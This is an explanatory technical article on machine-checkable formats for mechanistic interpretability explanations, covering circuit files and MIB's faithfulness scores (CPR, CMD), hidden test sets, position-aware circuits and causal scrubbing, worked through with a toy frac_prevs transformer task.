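# Machine-checkable formats for submitting mechanistic explanations of neural networks

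## What must an explanation contain before a program can test it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute internally, step by step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare it to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Nobody wrote the procedure a trained network follows, because training adjusts the network's weights automatically until the outputs are right. Researchers therefore have to propose a procedure and look for evidence that the network follows it. Such a proposal, called a mechanistic explanation, states which internal parts of the network produce a behaviour and what each part computes.

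Researchers usually publish mechanistic explanations of neural networks as prose with diagrams, and other researchers judge whether they are convincing. A machine-checkable format lets a program evaluate them instead. A submission is an explanation written in such a format, and a checker is the program that reads it, runs tests on the network and returns a score. It must be possible for a submission to fail those tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is falsifiable. They also want it to be "runnable", meaning pseudocode detailed enough that someone could imagine turning it into a working program.

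### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single letters. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The intermediate values it computes for a particular input are called its activations. These change from input to input, but the weights are fixed after training.

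Each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, and later layers can read that output.

A layer consists of several attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information between positions. In simplified form, one head outputs $A\,x\,W_{OV}$, where $x$ holds the residual streams of all positions. The matrix $A$ is computed for each input and sets how much weight each position gives to every other position. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is fixed by training and determines what the head reads from those positions and what it writes. The MLP multiplies each position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. It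 processes each position separately, so it can detect that a token is the letter "x" but cannot read from neighboring positions.

The attention heads in a layer work in parallel and each adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can treat every head, and every MLP layer, as a separate component. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), represents the network as a computation graph, with components as nodes and information flow between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of that graph claimed to be responsible for a behaviour.

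### A small task with a known mechanism

The task frac_prevs is small enough to follow by hand. At each position in a short row of letters, the network outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "x a x b", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) uses this task as the main example for its compiler, which turns short programs into transformer weights.

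The claimed mechanism has two steps. The MLP in the first layer marks each "x": it writes $m_j = 1$ at position $j$ if the letter there is "x" and $m_j = 0$ otherwise. A head in the second layer then averages the marks from the start of the row up to the current position $i$:

$$f_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} m_j$$

On "x a x b" the marks are 1, 0, 1, 0. At the third position the head gives weight 1/3 to each of the first three positions and gets (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

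In the compiled network this is true by construction. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the running share. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. The benchmark in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) includes a trained network for the same task. In that network, head 2 of the second layer (counting from zero) does the averaging, and nothing guarantees that the mark has its own clean axis. The paper's language-model agent measured the first-layer MLP's output for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the outputs for other letters, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 from each other.

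### Overwriting values inside the network

That measurement fits the claim, but it only shows that information about "x" is present. Researchers can often decode a variable from a network's activations even though the variable plays no part in the behaviour, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026). To find out whether the network uses the mark, someone has to change it and watch the output. An intervention does this by overwriting an internal value while the network runs. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, random noise or a value from another run (see the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, 2024).

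An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's information. Suppose a quarter of all letters in the data are "x". If the experimenter replaces every mark with the average mark, the claimed mechanism predicts an output of 1/4 at every position.

An interchange intervention replaces the value of one part of the network with the value that part takes on a different input, called the counterfactual input. If we take the first-layer MLP's output at the first position of the counterfactual input "a a x b" and put it into the run on "x a x b", the marks become 0, 0, 1, 0, and the outputs should become 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, even though the network still received an "x" at the start. Khan and colleagues' agent measured a normalised effect of about 0.97 when it replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, and about 0.99 for the reverse replacement. Both are close to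 the full switch that the claim predicts.

Papers do not all use these terms as defined here. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, whereas Mueller and colleagues also use "activation patching" for setting activations to zero or injecting noise. A program therefore needs more than "we patched the head" to determine which experiment to run.

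Mueller and colleagues note that counterfactual inputs have the advantage of setting a component only to values it would actually take. But the choice of counterfactual matters. Suppose a checker pairs "x a x b" with "x b x a". The marks are identical in both, so swapping them should change nothing, and a submission that denies the MLP any role in the task would pass as easily as the correct one. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. Their benchmark therefore fixes in advance which counterfactuals are paired with each input. The competition that grew out of it, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), keeps those pairings.

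### Why a prose claim cannot run

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model has to continue with "Mary". The circuit includes Name Mover Heads, which, according to the study, attend to earlier names in the sentence and copy them to the output.

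The claim "this head copies names" is easy to understand and may well be right, but it gives a program nothing to execute. It doesn't specify the sentences on which the head should copy, how strong the effect must be, or what should happen when the head is removed. The effect of removal is hard to predict. The same study found Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over when an experimenter knocks out the regular ones, so removing a head that does copy names may change the output less than its normal contribution would suggest.

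Later work has made the claim runnable in at least two ways. *ObserverBench* (2026) measures what the model loses when a set of heads disappears. Let $LD_i$ be the model's score (its logit) for the correct name minus its score for the wrong name on prompt $i$. The effect of removing the set of heads $m$ is then

$$Y_i(m) = LD_{i,\text{clean}} - LD_{i,\text{ablate}(m)}$$

so that $Y_i(m) = 1$ means the correct name's lead has shrunk by one logit. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) instead computes a name-copying score from a head's weights, without any prompt. All three of the original Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small qualify on that score. But head 8.11 of the same model (layer 8, head 11) scores 0.88, and it appears in none of the three groups of name heads that *ObserverBench* takes over from earlier work. In the larger GPT-2 medium the method turned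 up 31 name-copying heads beyond those already known.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. The weights show what a head would write if it attended to a name. Whether it attends to one in a given sentence depends on the matrix $A$, which depends on the sentence. The prose claim covers both readings, so a checker has to use one of them.

### What the checker needs

A submission that a program can test contains, or relies on the checker to supply, five things. With the entries for frac_prevs they look like this:

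1. The behaviour and the inputs on which it occurs: the running share of "x", on rows of letters up to some stated length.
2. The parts of the network that the claim refers to, under names a program can look up: the first-layer MLP and head 2 of the second layer.
3. What those parts compute: a mark of 1 for "x" and 0 for any other letter, then the average of the marks so far.
4. The tie between the computation and the network: the mark at position $j$ is the MLP's output at position $j$, and the running share is the head's output.
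5. A result that would count against the claim: after the swap from "a a x b", outputs that differ from 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 by more than a set tolerance.

An explanation must specify the inputs it covers because it can hold on one set of inputs and fail on another. Other conditions can matter as much. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a vision network with wiring taken from a connectome, found that effect sizes depended on the intervention and that the circuits meeting its criterion varied between trained copies of the network. It concludes that a mechanistic claim should state the model family, intervention, circuit representation and trained copy for which it holds.

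Stating what the parts compute adds information even when the outputs are already right, because different procedures can give the same outputs. For example, a network could solve frac_prevs by keeping a count of the "x"s and dividing by the position, and it would return 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 like the one above. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between matching a network's outputs and matching its intermediate steps, and they argue that only the second makes an explanation faithful to the network. In practice, "faithfulness" is a score for how closely the behaviour an explanation predicts matches the network's, and each checker has its own formula for it.

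Interventions alone don't settle the matter either because, as Hu and colleagues point out, one intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. Suppose that setting the MLP's output to zero ruins the network's answers. This fits the claim that the MLP marks each "x", but it fits equally well a rival claim that the MLP marks every letter that is *not* "x" and a later step subtracts the average from 1. The swap from "a a x b" can't distinguish the two claims, since both predict 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. A test can instead check the exact outputs after zeroing, which should be 0 everywhere under the original claim and 1 everywhere under the rival. Even this works only if a zero activation means "no mark", which is true in the compiled network but may not be in a trained one. This is a practical reason for an explanation to state in full how its computation corresponds to the network's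 activations.

Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation first and then derive predictions from it, including where the effect should appear and which later quantities should or should not change. Khan and colleagues similarly tell their agent that a good hypothesis specifies what the component computes, which positions or tokens it works on and what it contributes downstream. The agent must write down the expected result before it runs the experiment, and it should count the hypothesis as refuted if the outcome is ambiguous.

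A test can still miss part of a claim. In one example, an agent studying a network that flags spam keywords proposed that an MLP detects spam by combining features from earlier tokens. It planned to overwrite the MLP's output at spam positions, silence one neuron and see whether performance fell. No outcome would have counted against the claim that the MLP uses features from earlier tokens.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that analysed the same algorithmic task and produced contradictory explanations that both looked valid. The lack of a decisive test has left the field with both answers. A fixed format would have required each group to commit to predictions, and a checker could then have looked for an intervention on which the predictions differ, although the format itself would not have shown which group was right.

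### Why the tests stay hidden

If submitters can see every test input, they can fit the explanation to those inputs. Suppose a submitter describes the head in frac_prevs as averaging only the current position and the two before it. This explanation predicts the output correctly on every row of up to three letters. On "x a a b", however, the network outputs 1/4 at the last position, while the explanation predicts 0. A submitter who tuned the explanation on three-letter rows would not have seen this error.

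A hidden test is a set of inputs or interventions that the submitter cannot see. *Evaluating Explanations* states the reasoning behind it in terms of probability. Here $x_T$ is the data available when an explanation $E$ was written, and $x_I$ is data that arrived later. A high $P(x_T \mid E)$ shows that the explanation fits what its author already knew, like a good score on training data. A high $P(x_I \mid E)$ is stronger evidence, because the author could not adjust the explanation to fit $x_I$. The new data may come from the same source as the old, or someone may choose it to try to break the explanation. For frac_prevs, the first would mean drawing new three-letter rows, and the second would mean moving to four letters.

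Mueller and colleagues give submitters a public test set for quick trials and keep a private one for the leaderboard. For the task with Mary and John, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data. They also worry that a whole field can slowly overfit by refining its methods on the same few tasks, so two of their four tasks are ones that interpretability researchers had hardly studied.

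Hiding the inputs does not stop an agent from reciting a published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the GPT-2 name circuit, recited from memory, that lists heads 9.6 and 9.9 as primary name movers, 10.10 as a backup and 10.7 as a head that works against the name. All four match the published roles. An agent that can recite this can score well against the published answer without running an experiment, so Khan and colleagues left both versions of the task out of their benchmark. A checker that runs interventions would also pass the recited circuit, and it should if the circuit is right. The score would then be evidence about the circuit but not about the agent's ability to find one.

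Several submission formats now exist: a circuit, an algorithm with a correspondence map, a program, a set of labelled features, and a proof or numerical estimate. They differ mainly in which of the five entries the submitter has to fill in.

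## What does a circuit file claim, and how is it scored?

A circuit file lists the parts of a network that the submitter believes are responsible for a behaviour. The submitter predicts that the network will behave the same way on the task even if every other part carries information from a different input. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has a track that tests this prediction automatically and ranks the results on a public leaderboard. A separate track, for the variables of an algorithm, uses a different format.

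### What goes into the file

A submitter prepares one folder for each combination of model and task, such as GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), the task with the sentences about Mary and John. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes the file in the folder as a dictionary with one key for each node and edge of the computation graph. Each value is either a yes/no label for whether that node or edge is in the circuit or a number for its importance.

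BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the competition's call for submissions, accepts either one file of importance scores or nine files of yes/no entries. If the file holds scores, the checker builds circuits of different sizes by keeping the highest-scoring edges. The circuits in the nine yes/no files may contain at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the network's edges, respectively.

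The frac_prevs network is small enough to write out. Take the compiled version, with one attention head per layer. Its graph has an input node, a head and an MLP in the first layer (a0 and m0), a head and an MLP in the second (a1 and m1), and an output node. Each component can read from everything before it. A head reads in three ways: its queries and keys set the attention weights, and its values supply what it copies. If each of these counts as a separate edge, three edges lead into a0, two into m0, nine into a1, four into m1 and five into the output, which makes 23. Only three of them carry the mechanism, so a yes/no file (with simplified names) would look like this:

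```
{
  "input -> m0":        true,
  "m0 -> a1 (values)":  true,
  "a1 -> output":       true,
  ... the other 20 edges: false
}
```

To produce a file of importance scores, the submitter could overwrite one edge at a time with the value it carries on the counterfactual row "a a x b" and record how far the output at the third position of "x a x b" falls. Each of the three edges above would score 1/3, because overwriting any one of them lowers the output from 2/3 to 1/3. The other 20 edges would score 0.

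### Running the circuit alone

To test a circuit, the checker runs the network on the original input but replaces the activations outside the circuit with counterfactual ones. Each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the checker can do this for single edges by replacing only the terms that belong to excluded edges.

It then measures one number, $m$. In MIB this is the logit difference between the correct answer for the original input and the correct answer for the counterfactual input. The faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ in a network $\mathcal{N}$ is

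$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. Suppose the full network prefers "Mary" to the counterfactual name by 3 logits, and the empty circuit prefers the counterfactual name by 3, so that $m(\emptyset) = -3$. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 1.8 logits has $f = (1.8 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.8$. It recovers 80 percent of the gap between the empty circuit and the full network.

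The same calculation works for frac_prevs if $m$ is the output at the third position. The full network gives 2/3. The empty circuit gives 1/3, since all its activations come from "a a x b". The three-edge circuit gives 2/3, so $f = 1$. If the submitter leaves out the edge from m0 to a1, the output drops to 1/3 and $f = 0$.

This test cannot detect every omission. The head in frac_prevs has to average over the positions up to the current one, and it may get those positions from the input through its query and key edges. The three-edge file omits these edges and still scores 1, because "x a x b" and "a a x b" have the same positions. Counterfactual ablation removes only information that differs between the two inputs, so a perfect score doesn't mean the circuit could do the task by itself.

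The score also depends on only two answers. A circuit with $f = 1$ has the right logit difference between them but could still give a third word a higher logit than either.

### Counting the edges

Any circuit can reach $f = 1$ by including the whole network, so the checker has to take size into account. Some submitters select edges, others select whole components or single dimensions of a component's output. Mueller and colleagues convert all of these to a weighted edge count:

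$$|\mathcal{C}| = \sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}} \frac{|N_u \cap N_\mathcal{C}|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of dimensions in the output of component $u$, and $N_\mathcal{C}$ is the set of dimensions that the circuit includes. A full edge counts as 1. In the compiled frac_prevs network, m0 writes to a stream of 14 dimensions and the mark takes up one of them, so an edge from m0 to a1 that keeps only that dimension counts as 1/14. A whole node counts as much as all its outgoing edges together. The checker divides the total by the number of possible edges to get the circuit's size as a proportion, $k$.

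### From a curve to two scores

Most methods for finding circuits rank the edges and then cut the list off somewhere. The cutoff is arbitrary, and a comparison at one size could favour a method that happens to do well there. Mueller and colleagues therefore plot $f$ against $k$ and compute two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk$$

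The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, and 0 is best. The checker can't test every size, so it measures $f$ at the nine sizes listed above and at $k = 1$, and joins the points with straight lines.

The three-edge circuit for frac_prevs makes up 13 percent of the graph. The files for 10 percent and below can hold at most two edges, so their circuits have $f = 0$. From 20 percent up, $f = 1$. The CPR is then 0.85 and the CMD about 0.15, even though the edges are ranked perfectly. Mueller and colleagues note that the best and worst possible values are hard to anticipate in a realistic network, and the example suggests how much they can depend on the size of the graph. A CMD is mainly useful for comparing methods on the same model and task.

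The spacing of the test sizes also affects the score. When straight lines join the points, the circuit with half of all edges gets 40 percent of the weight, and the circuit with 1 percent of the edges gets less than 1 percent. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 2 percent of the edges and everything from 5 percent on would get a CMD of 0.034. If its circuits also recovered everything at 2 percent, the CMD would be 0.014. The scores therefore give very little weight to small circuits, which researchers usually want because they can study them by hand.

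The same arithmetic explains the random baseline's scores. If a random ranking recovers nothing until all the edges are restored, the last straight line, from $f = 0$ at 50 percent of edges to $f = 1$ at 100 percent, gives a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Papers report these figures for IOI on GPT-2 small.

### Why CPR can exceed 1

Some components, like head 10.7 in the name task, work against the correct answer. A circuit that leaves out such a component can favor the correct answer more strongly than the full network does. In the example with logits of 3 and −3, a circuit that favored "Mary" by 4.2 logits would have $f = (4.2 + 3)/6 = 1.2$. When this happens at many circuit sizes, the area under the curve rises above 1.

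CPR rewards this, and CMD penalises it. Mueller and colleagues say that earlier work used "faithfulness" for two separate goals: finding the parts that help a model perform a task, and finding every part that measurably helps or harms its performance. They recommend CPR for the first goal and CMD for explaining the full algorithm the model carries out.

A submitter can do well on both CPR and CMD with the same scores file, because the checker can rank the edges in two ways. For CPR, edges with large positive scores come first. For CMD, Mueller and colleagues rank edges by absolute value, so a strongly harmful edge enters the circuit early. The two rankings produce different circuits, and must do so whenever CPR is far above 1 and CMD is near 0, because for any single series of circuits CMD is at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1. The two numbers in one row of the leaderboard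 may therefore come from different circuits.

### Where the importance scores come from

The direct way to score an edge is to overwrite it with its counterfactual value and measure the change in $m$. This takes one run of the network per edge, which is too expensive for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from the gradient. For an edge from component $i$ to component $j$, the estimate is

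$$I_{ij} = (a_i - \tilde a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_j}$$

where $a_i$ and $\tilde a_i$ are the outputs of $i$ on the original and the counterfactual input, $h_j$ is the input to $j$, and $z$ is the model's output. The first factor measures how much the edge's content would change, and the second how sensitive the output is to a small change there. A variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, repeats the estimate at several points between the two inputs (five in MIB's baselines), because a gradient at one point can be a poor guide to a large change.

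Both the direct method and EAP consider one edge at a time, while the checker removes thousands together. The difference matters when components can stand in for each other. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example inside a single attention head. The head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the attention score for either of the first two positions shifts its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Each score therefore looks unimportant when tested alone, but removing both lowers the output.

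Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks in such cases as well. Their method, GIM, flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, so that positions with different values enter the calculation and the gradient no longer cancels. In the same pass, it also corrects a double count that occurs when two factors depend on the same input. In their example, the input is 3 and the product of the two factors is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360, which GIM halves to 180. Edin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on the public test set of MIB's circuit track.

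### What submissions have scored

MIB's private test set has 1,000 examples each for IOI, addition and subtraction, 50 multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and 1,188 easy and 586 hard school science questions from ARC. BlackboxNLP limited entrants to two submissions a week, which makes it harder to tune a method against the hidden inputs by trial and error.

Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track in 2025. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of four methods, three of them versions of EAP, and called the result a hybrid ensemble. Nikankin and colleagues noticed that an edge's score can be positive on one sample of the data and negative on another. They recomputed the scores on resampled data, dropped edges whose sign was unstable, and reserved a fixed share of each circuit for positive edges. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input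 to output instead of single edges.

The table shows selected results from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, with CMD before the slash and CPR after it. A dash means the team did not submit or the paper lists no value.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | Object colours, Llama-3.1 8B | ARC easy, Gemma-2 2B | ARC hard, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 / – | 0.74 / – | 0.68 / – | 0.74 / – |
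| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.04 / 1.08 | 0.18 / 0.82 |
| EAP-IG (on inputs) | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.14 / 1.05 | 0.04 / 1.53 | 0.22 / 0.98 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | – | – | – |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.45 / 1.22 | 0.03 / 1.63 | – |

Random scores get a CPR between 0.25 and 0.32 across all models and tasks in Edin and colleagues' comparison on the public test set.

Every method in the table scores far better than chance almost everywhere, so the rankings contain information about the network. On IOI with GPT-2 small, however, CMD barely separates the methods. The difference between 0.03 and 0.02 is so small that it could come equally from circuits with fewer than 5 percent of the edges or from a slight difference at 50 percent. CPR still separates them, from 1.20 for EAP to 2.43 for the ensemble, but a value of 2.43 means that the circuits score far above the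 full network over much of the curve, so they identify helpful parts but are poor models of what GPT-2 does.

The harder tasks leave more room for improvement. The best CMD on the hard ARC questions is 0.18, from plain EAP, and no team submitted an entry for that task. On the questions about object colours, Nikankin and colleagues' method improves CPR over EAP-IG but does much worse on CMD, though a single score on 50 private examples is weak evidence. Methods can also fail to transfer between models. Brunello and colleagues' path method reaches a CMD of 0.02 on IOI with GPT-2 small, but 0.57 with the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5.

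*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* concludes that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric. Its baseline CMD values are identical to those in the original benchmark paper, so comparing them doesn't show how much worse a method does on private inputs than on public ones. A later paper that uses the benchmark, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), adapts MIB's integrated-gradient baselines to another attribution rule, RelP. It reports the best CMD on three of five tasks with Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

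A circuit can score well on the curve even if its list of edges is wrong. To check the list, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to carry out a circuit they had specified in advance, then measured how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. The measure, AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one at chance. One version of EAP-IG reached 0.81 and plain EAP 0.73. Overwriting each edge directly scored only 0.28, below the random baseline's 0.44, although the same procedure had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI with GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its results may be uneven because it runs slowly, which forced them to use fewer examples. Researchers can run this check only on models whose true circuit they already know.

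### Verdicts before leaderboards

A leaderboard has no pass mark, but earlier researchers tried to set one by treating a circuit as a statistical hypothesis that data can reject. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains parts it doesn't need. The paper applies these tests to six circuits from the literature. Hand-built circuits met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

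MIB moved away from judging individual circuits. Its curve rewards small circuits automatically, whereas earlier measures of whether a circuit was minimal required someone to analyse it by hand. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of size works mainly as a relative comparison. The leaderboard can rank two methods for finding the name circuit, but it has no threshold for calling the circuit established. This is a sensible trade-off for a research community that wants better methods, but the older tests are more useful for checking whether a particular explanation holds.

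### One graph for every position

MIB's dictionary has one entry for each edge, and that entry applies at every token position. This is harmless for frac_prevs because the MLP performs the same function on each letter. But in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a head may matter only at the second "John", and the file has to either include it at every position or leave it out entirely.

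Ignoring position affects the scores as well as the circuit. A method that sums over positions will discard an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, because the total is 0. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank an edge with a large effect at one. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured both problems on IOI with GPT-2 small in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. They ranked the edges once with a sum that lets positions cancel and once with a sum that doesn't. The top 1 percent of the two lists differed in 17.1 percent of their edges, compared with 3.9 percent when only the data sample changed. For edges with small effects at many positions, the figures were 17.5 and 3.6 percent.

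Their solution gives every component a separate node at each token position. Attention carries information between positions, so each head has additional edges for every pair of positions, one each for the value it copies, the key and the query. To score such an edge, the method recalculates the head's output with only that vector replaced and multiplies the change by the gradient, as EAP does. For IOI, the graph has on average about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and more than 25 million in Llama-3 8B.

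Position labels only make sense if position 5 plays the same role in every example. In most datasets it doesn't, since sentences vary in length. Haklay and colleagues therefore introduce a dataset schema, which divides each example into labelled spans in a fixed order. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the span "war" could have the label "Subject". In another example "Black Plague" has the same label, although it takes more tokens. The circuit is then a graph over spans. If $g_x(e')$ is the score of a token-level edge $e'$ on example $x$, the score of an edge $e$ between spans is

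$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{e'\in f_S^x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $f_S^x(e)$ is the set of token-level edges in $x$ that run between those spans. To test the circuit on an example, a program translates every chosen edge back into the corresponding token-level edges and ablates the rest.

Writing schemas by hand takes knowledge of both the task and the network being studied, so Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write and apply them. Claude drafts three schemas from small samples and merges them into one. A program then checks that the spans appear in order and cover the whole text. In one version, Claude is also given the tokens that most affect the network's predictions.

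They tested the resulting circuits in GPT-2 small and Llama-3 8B, using 500 examples to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. Besides IOI, the tasks were Greater-Than, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, and Winobias, which tests for gender bias in how a model resolves pronouns. Their main measure is hard faithfulness, which checks whether the circuit and the full network predict the same next token. This is stricter than MIB's formula in one respect, because a circuit would fail if it gave a third word the highest logit.

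Circuits with positions reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits without them on all three tasks. On Greater-Than, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. Schemas from the language model did about as well as human ones when it was given information about which tokens were important, and slightly better on IOI with Llama-3 8B. Without that information, it put all four digits of the starting year in Greater-Than into one span, while the human schema separated the first two digits from the last two. The circuits from its schema were less faithful at small sizes.

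The schema requires every example to have the same spans in the same order, so "When Mary and John went" and "When John and Mary went", with John as the giver in both, had to become separate datasets with separate circuits. In a hidden test, the submitter could not see the sentences, so the checker would have to divide them into spans itself, and a mistake in doing so would lower the score of a correct circuit.

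### A place without a computation

A testable explanation needs five entries. The submitter of a circuit file fills in only the names of the parts, and MIB supplies the task, the counterfactual inputs and the measure of success. Even a circuit with positions leaves out what its parts compute and how that computation relates to the network's activations.

The three-edge file for frac_prevs still commits its author to the claim that 20 other edges are irrelevant, at least for information on which the paired rows differ, and the checker can test that claim. But the rival explanation, that the MLP marks every letter that is *not* "x", leads to an identical file, because the same three edges carry the information. Both explanations therefore get the same score at every size. A larger test set can't separate them, because the format has no place to state how they differ.

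A yes/no file loses information about the name circuit in the same way. It marks both name mover 9.9 and head 10.7 as "true", although 9.9 raises the name's logit and 10.7 lowers it.

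## How does causal scrubbing turn a hypothesis into a test?

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a format in which the submitter also states what each part of a circuit computes. The checker uses that statement to decide which activations it may exchange between inputs. If the MLP in frac_prevs only marks whether a letter is "x", its outputs for "a" and "b" should be interchangeable. In a single run, the checker makes every exchange the submission allows and tests whether the network still does its task.

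### Two graphs and a map

A submission, called a hypothesis in this literature, is a triple $(G, I, c)$ that explains the average of some number $f(x)$ over a dataset $D$. Usually $f$ is the network's loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are.

- $G$ is a computation graph that calculates $f$, including the network itself.
- $I$, the interpretation, is a smaller graph whose nodes compute simple features of the input, such as "is letter 2 an x?"
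- $c$, the correspondence, pairs each node of $I$ with a different node of $G$. If an edge connects two nodes in $I$, an edge must also connect their partners in $G$.

By leaving a node of $G$ without a partner, the submitter claims that it is unimportant for the behaviour.

For frac_prevs, let $D$ be all rows of four letters drawn from "x", "a", "b" and "d", each equally likely, and let $f$ be the squared error of the output at the third position. The interpretation has a mark for each of the first three letters and a node for the average of those marks. The correspondence pairs each mark with the MLP's output at that letter's position, and the average with the output of the second-layer head.

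The correspondence does not specify how an activation represents a mark of 1. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues write in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, that the mapping "has no content" in this respect. The checker therefore tests the weaker claim that if a node of $I$ has the same value on two inputs, its partner's activations on those inputs are interchangeable.

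Like a circuit file, causal scrubbing can't distinguish the original explanation of frac_prevs from the rival explanation that the MLP marks every letter that is *not* "x", because both sort the letters into the same two groups. But it can reject the claim that the MLP marks each "a". Under that claim, "x" and "b" would be interchangeable, but swapping them would make the output wrong.

### Why the submitter may redraw the network

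Redwood Research allows $G$ to be any graph that gives the same value of $f$ as the network on every input, so it doesn't have to follow the usual division into heads and MLPs. Submitters need this freedom to make claims about parts of the network that aren't nodes in the usual graph. For example, to claim that only the mark's dimension matters in the compiled frac_prevs network, the submitter splits the MLP's output into two nodes, one for that dimension and one for the rest, and matches only the first to a node in $I$. The hypothesis above also rewrites the usual graph, because it treats the MLP at each position as a separate node.

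A submitter can even test a formula for an activation. Suppose $\varphi(x)$ is the predicted output of a component whose real output is $a(x)$. Then

$$a(x) = \varphi(x) + \big(a(x) - \varphi(x)\big)$$

is true whatever the formula is. The submitter claims that only $\varphi(x)$ matters, and the checker takes the error term from a random input. If the formula is poor, the error term contains information the network needs and the score falls. This supplies some of what the correspondence leaves out, since $\varphi$ ties a variable to particular activations. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* recommends the technique especially for variables that are quantities. It also concedes that many permitted rewrites are unenlightening, such as replacing part of a graph with a lookup table.

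### From the output back to the input

The checker begins at the output node and works backwards:

1. It draws a reference input at random from $D$.
2. It looks at the node's parents, meaning the nodes whose values it reads.
3. For each important parent, it draws a new input on which the parent's partner in $I$ has the same value as on the reference. This new input becomes the reference for that parent, and the checker repeats the procedure from step 2 there.
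4. For the unimportant parents, it draws one input from the whole dataset and uses their activations on it. All unimportant parents of the same node share this input.
5. Once it has values for all the parents, it computes the node's own value and passes it on towards the output.

The average of $f$ over many such runs is the scrubbed expectation, $E_{\text{scrubbed}}$. This should be close to the ordinary average of $f$ if the hypothesis is accurate.

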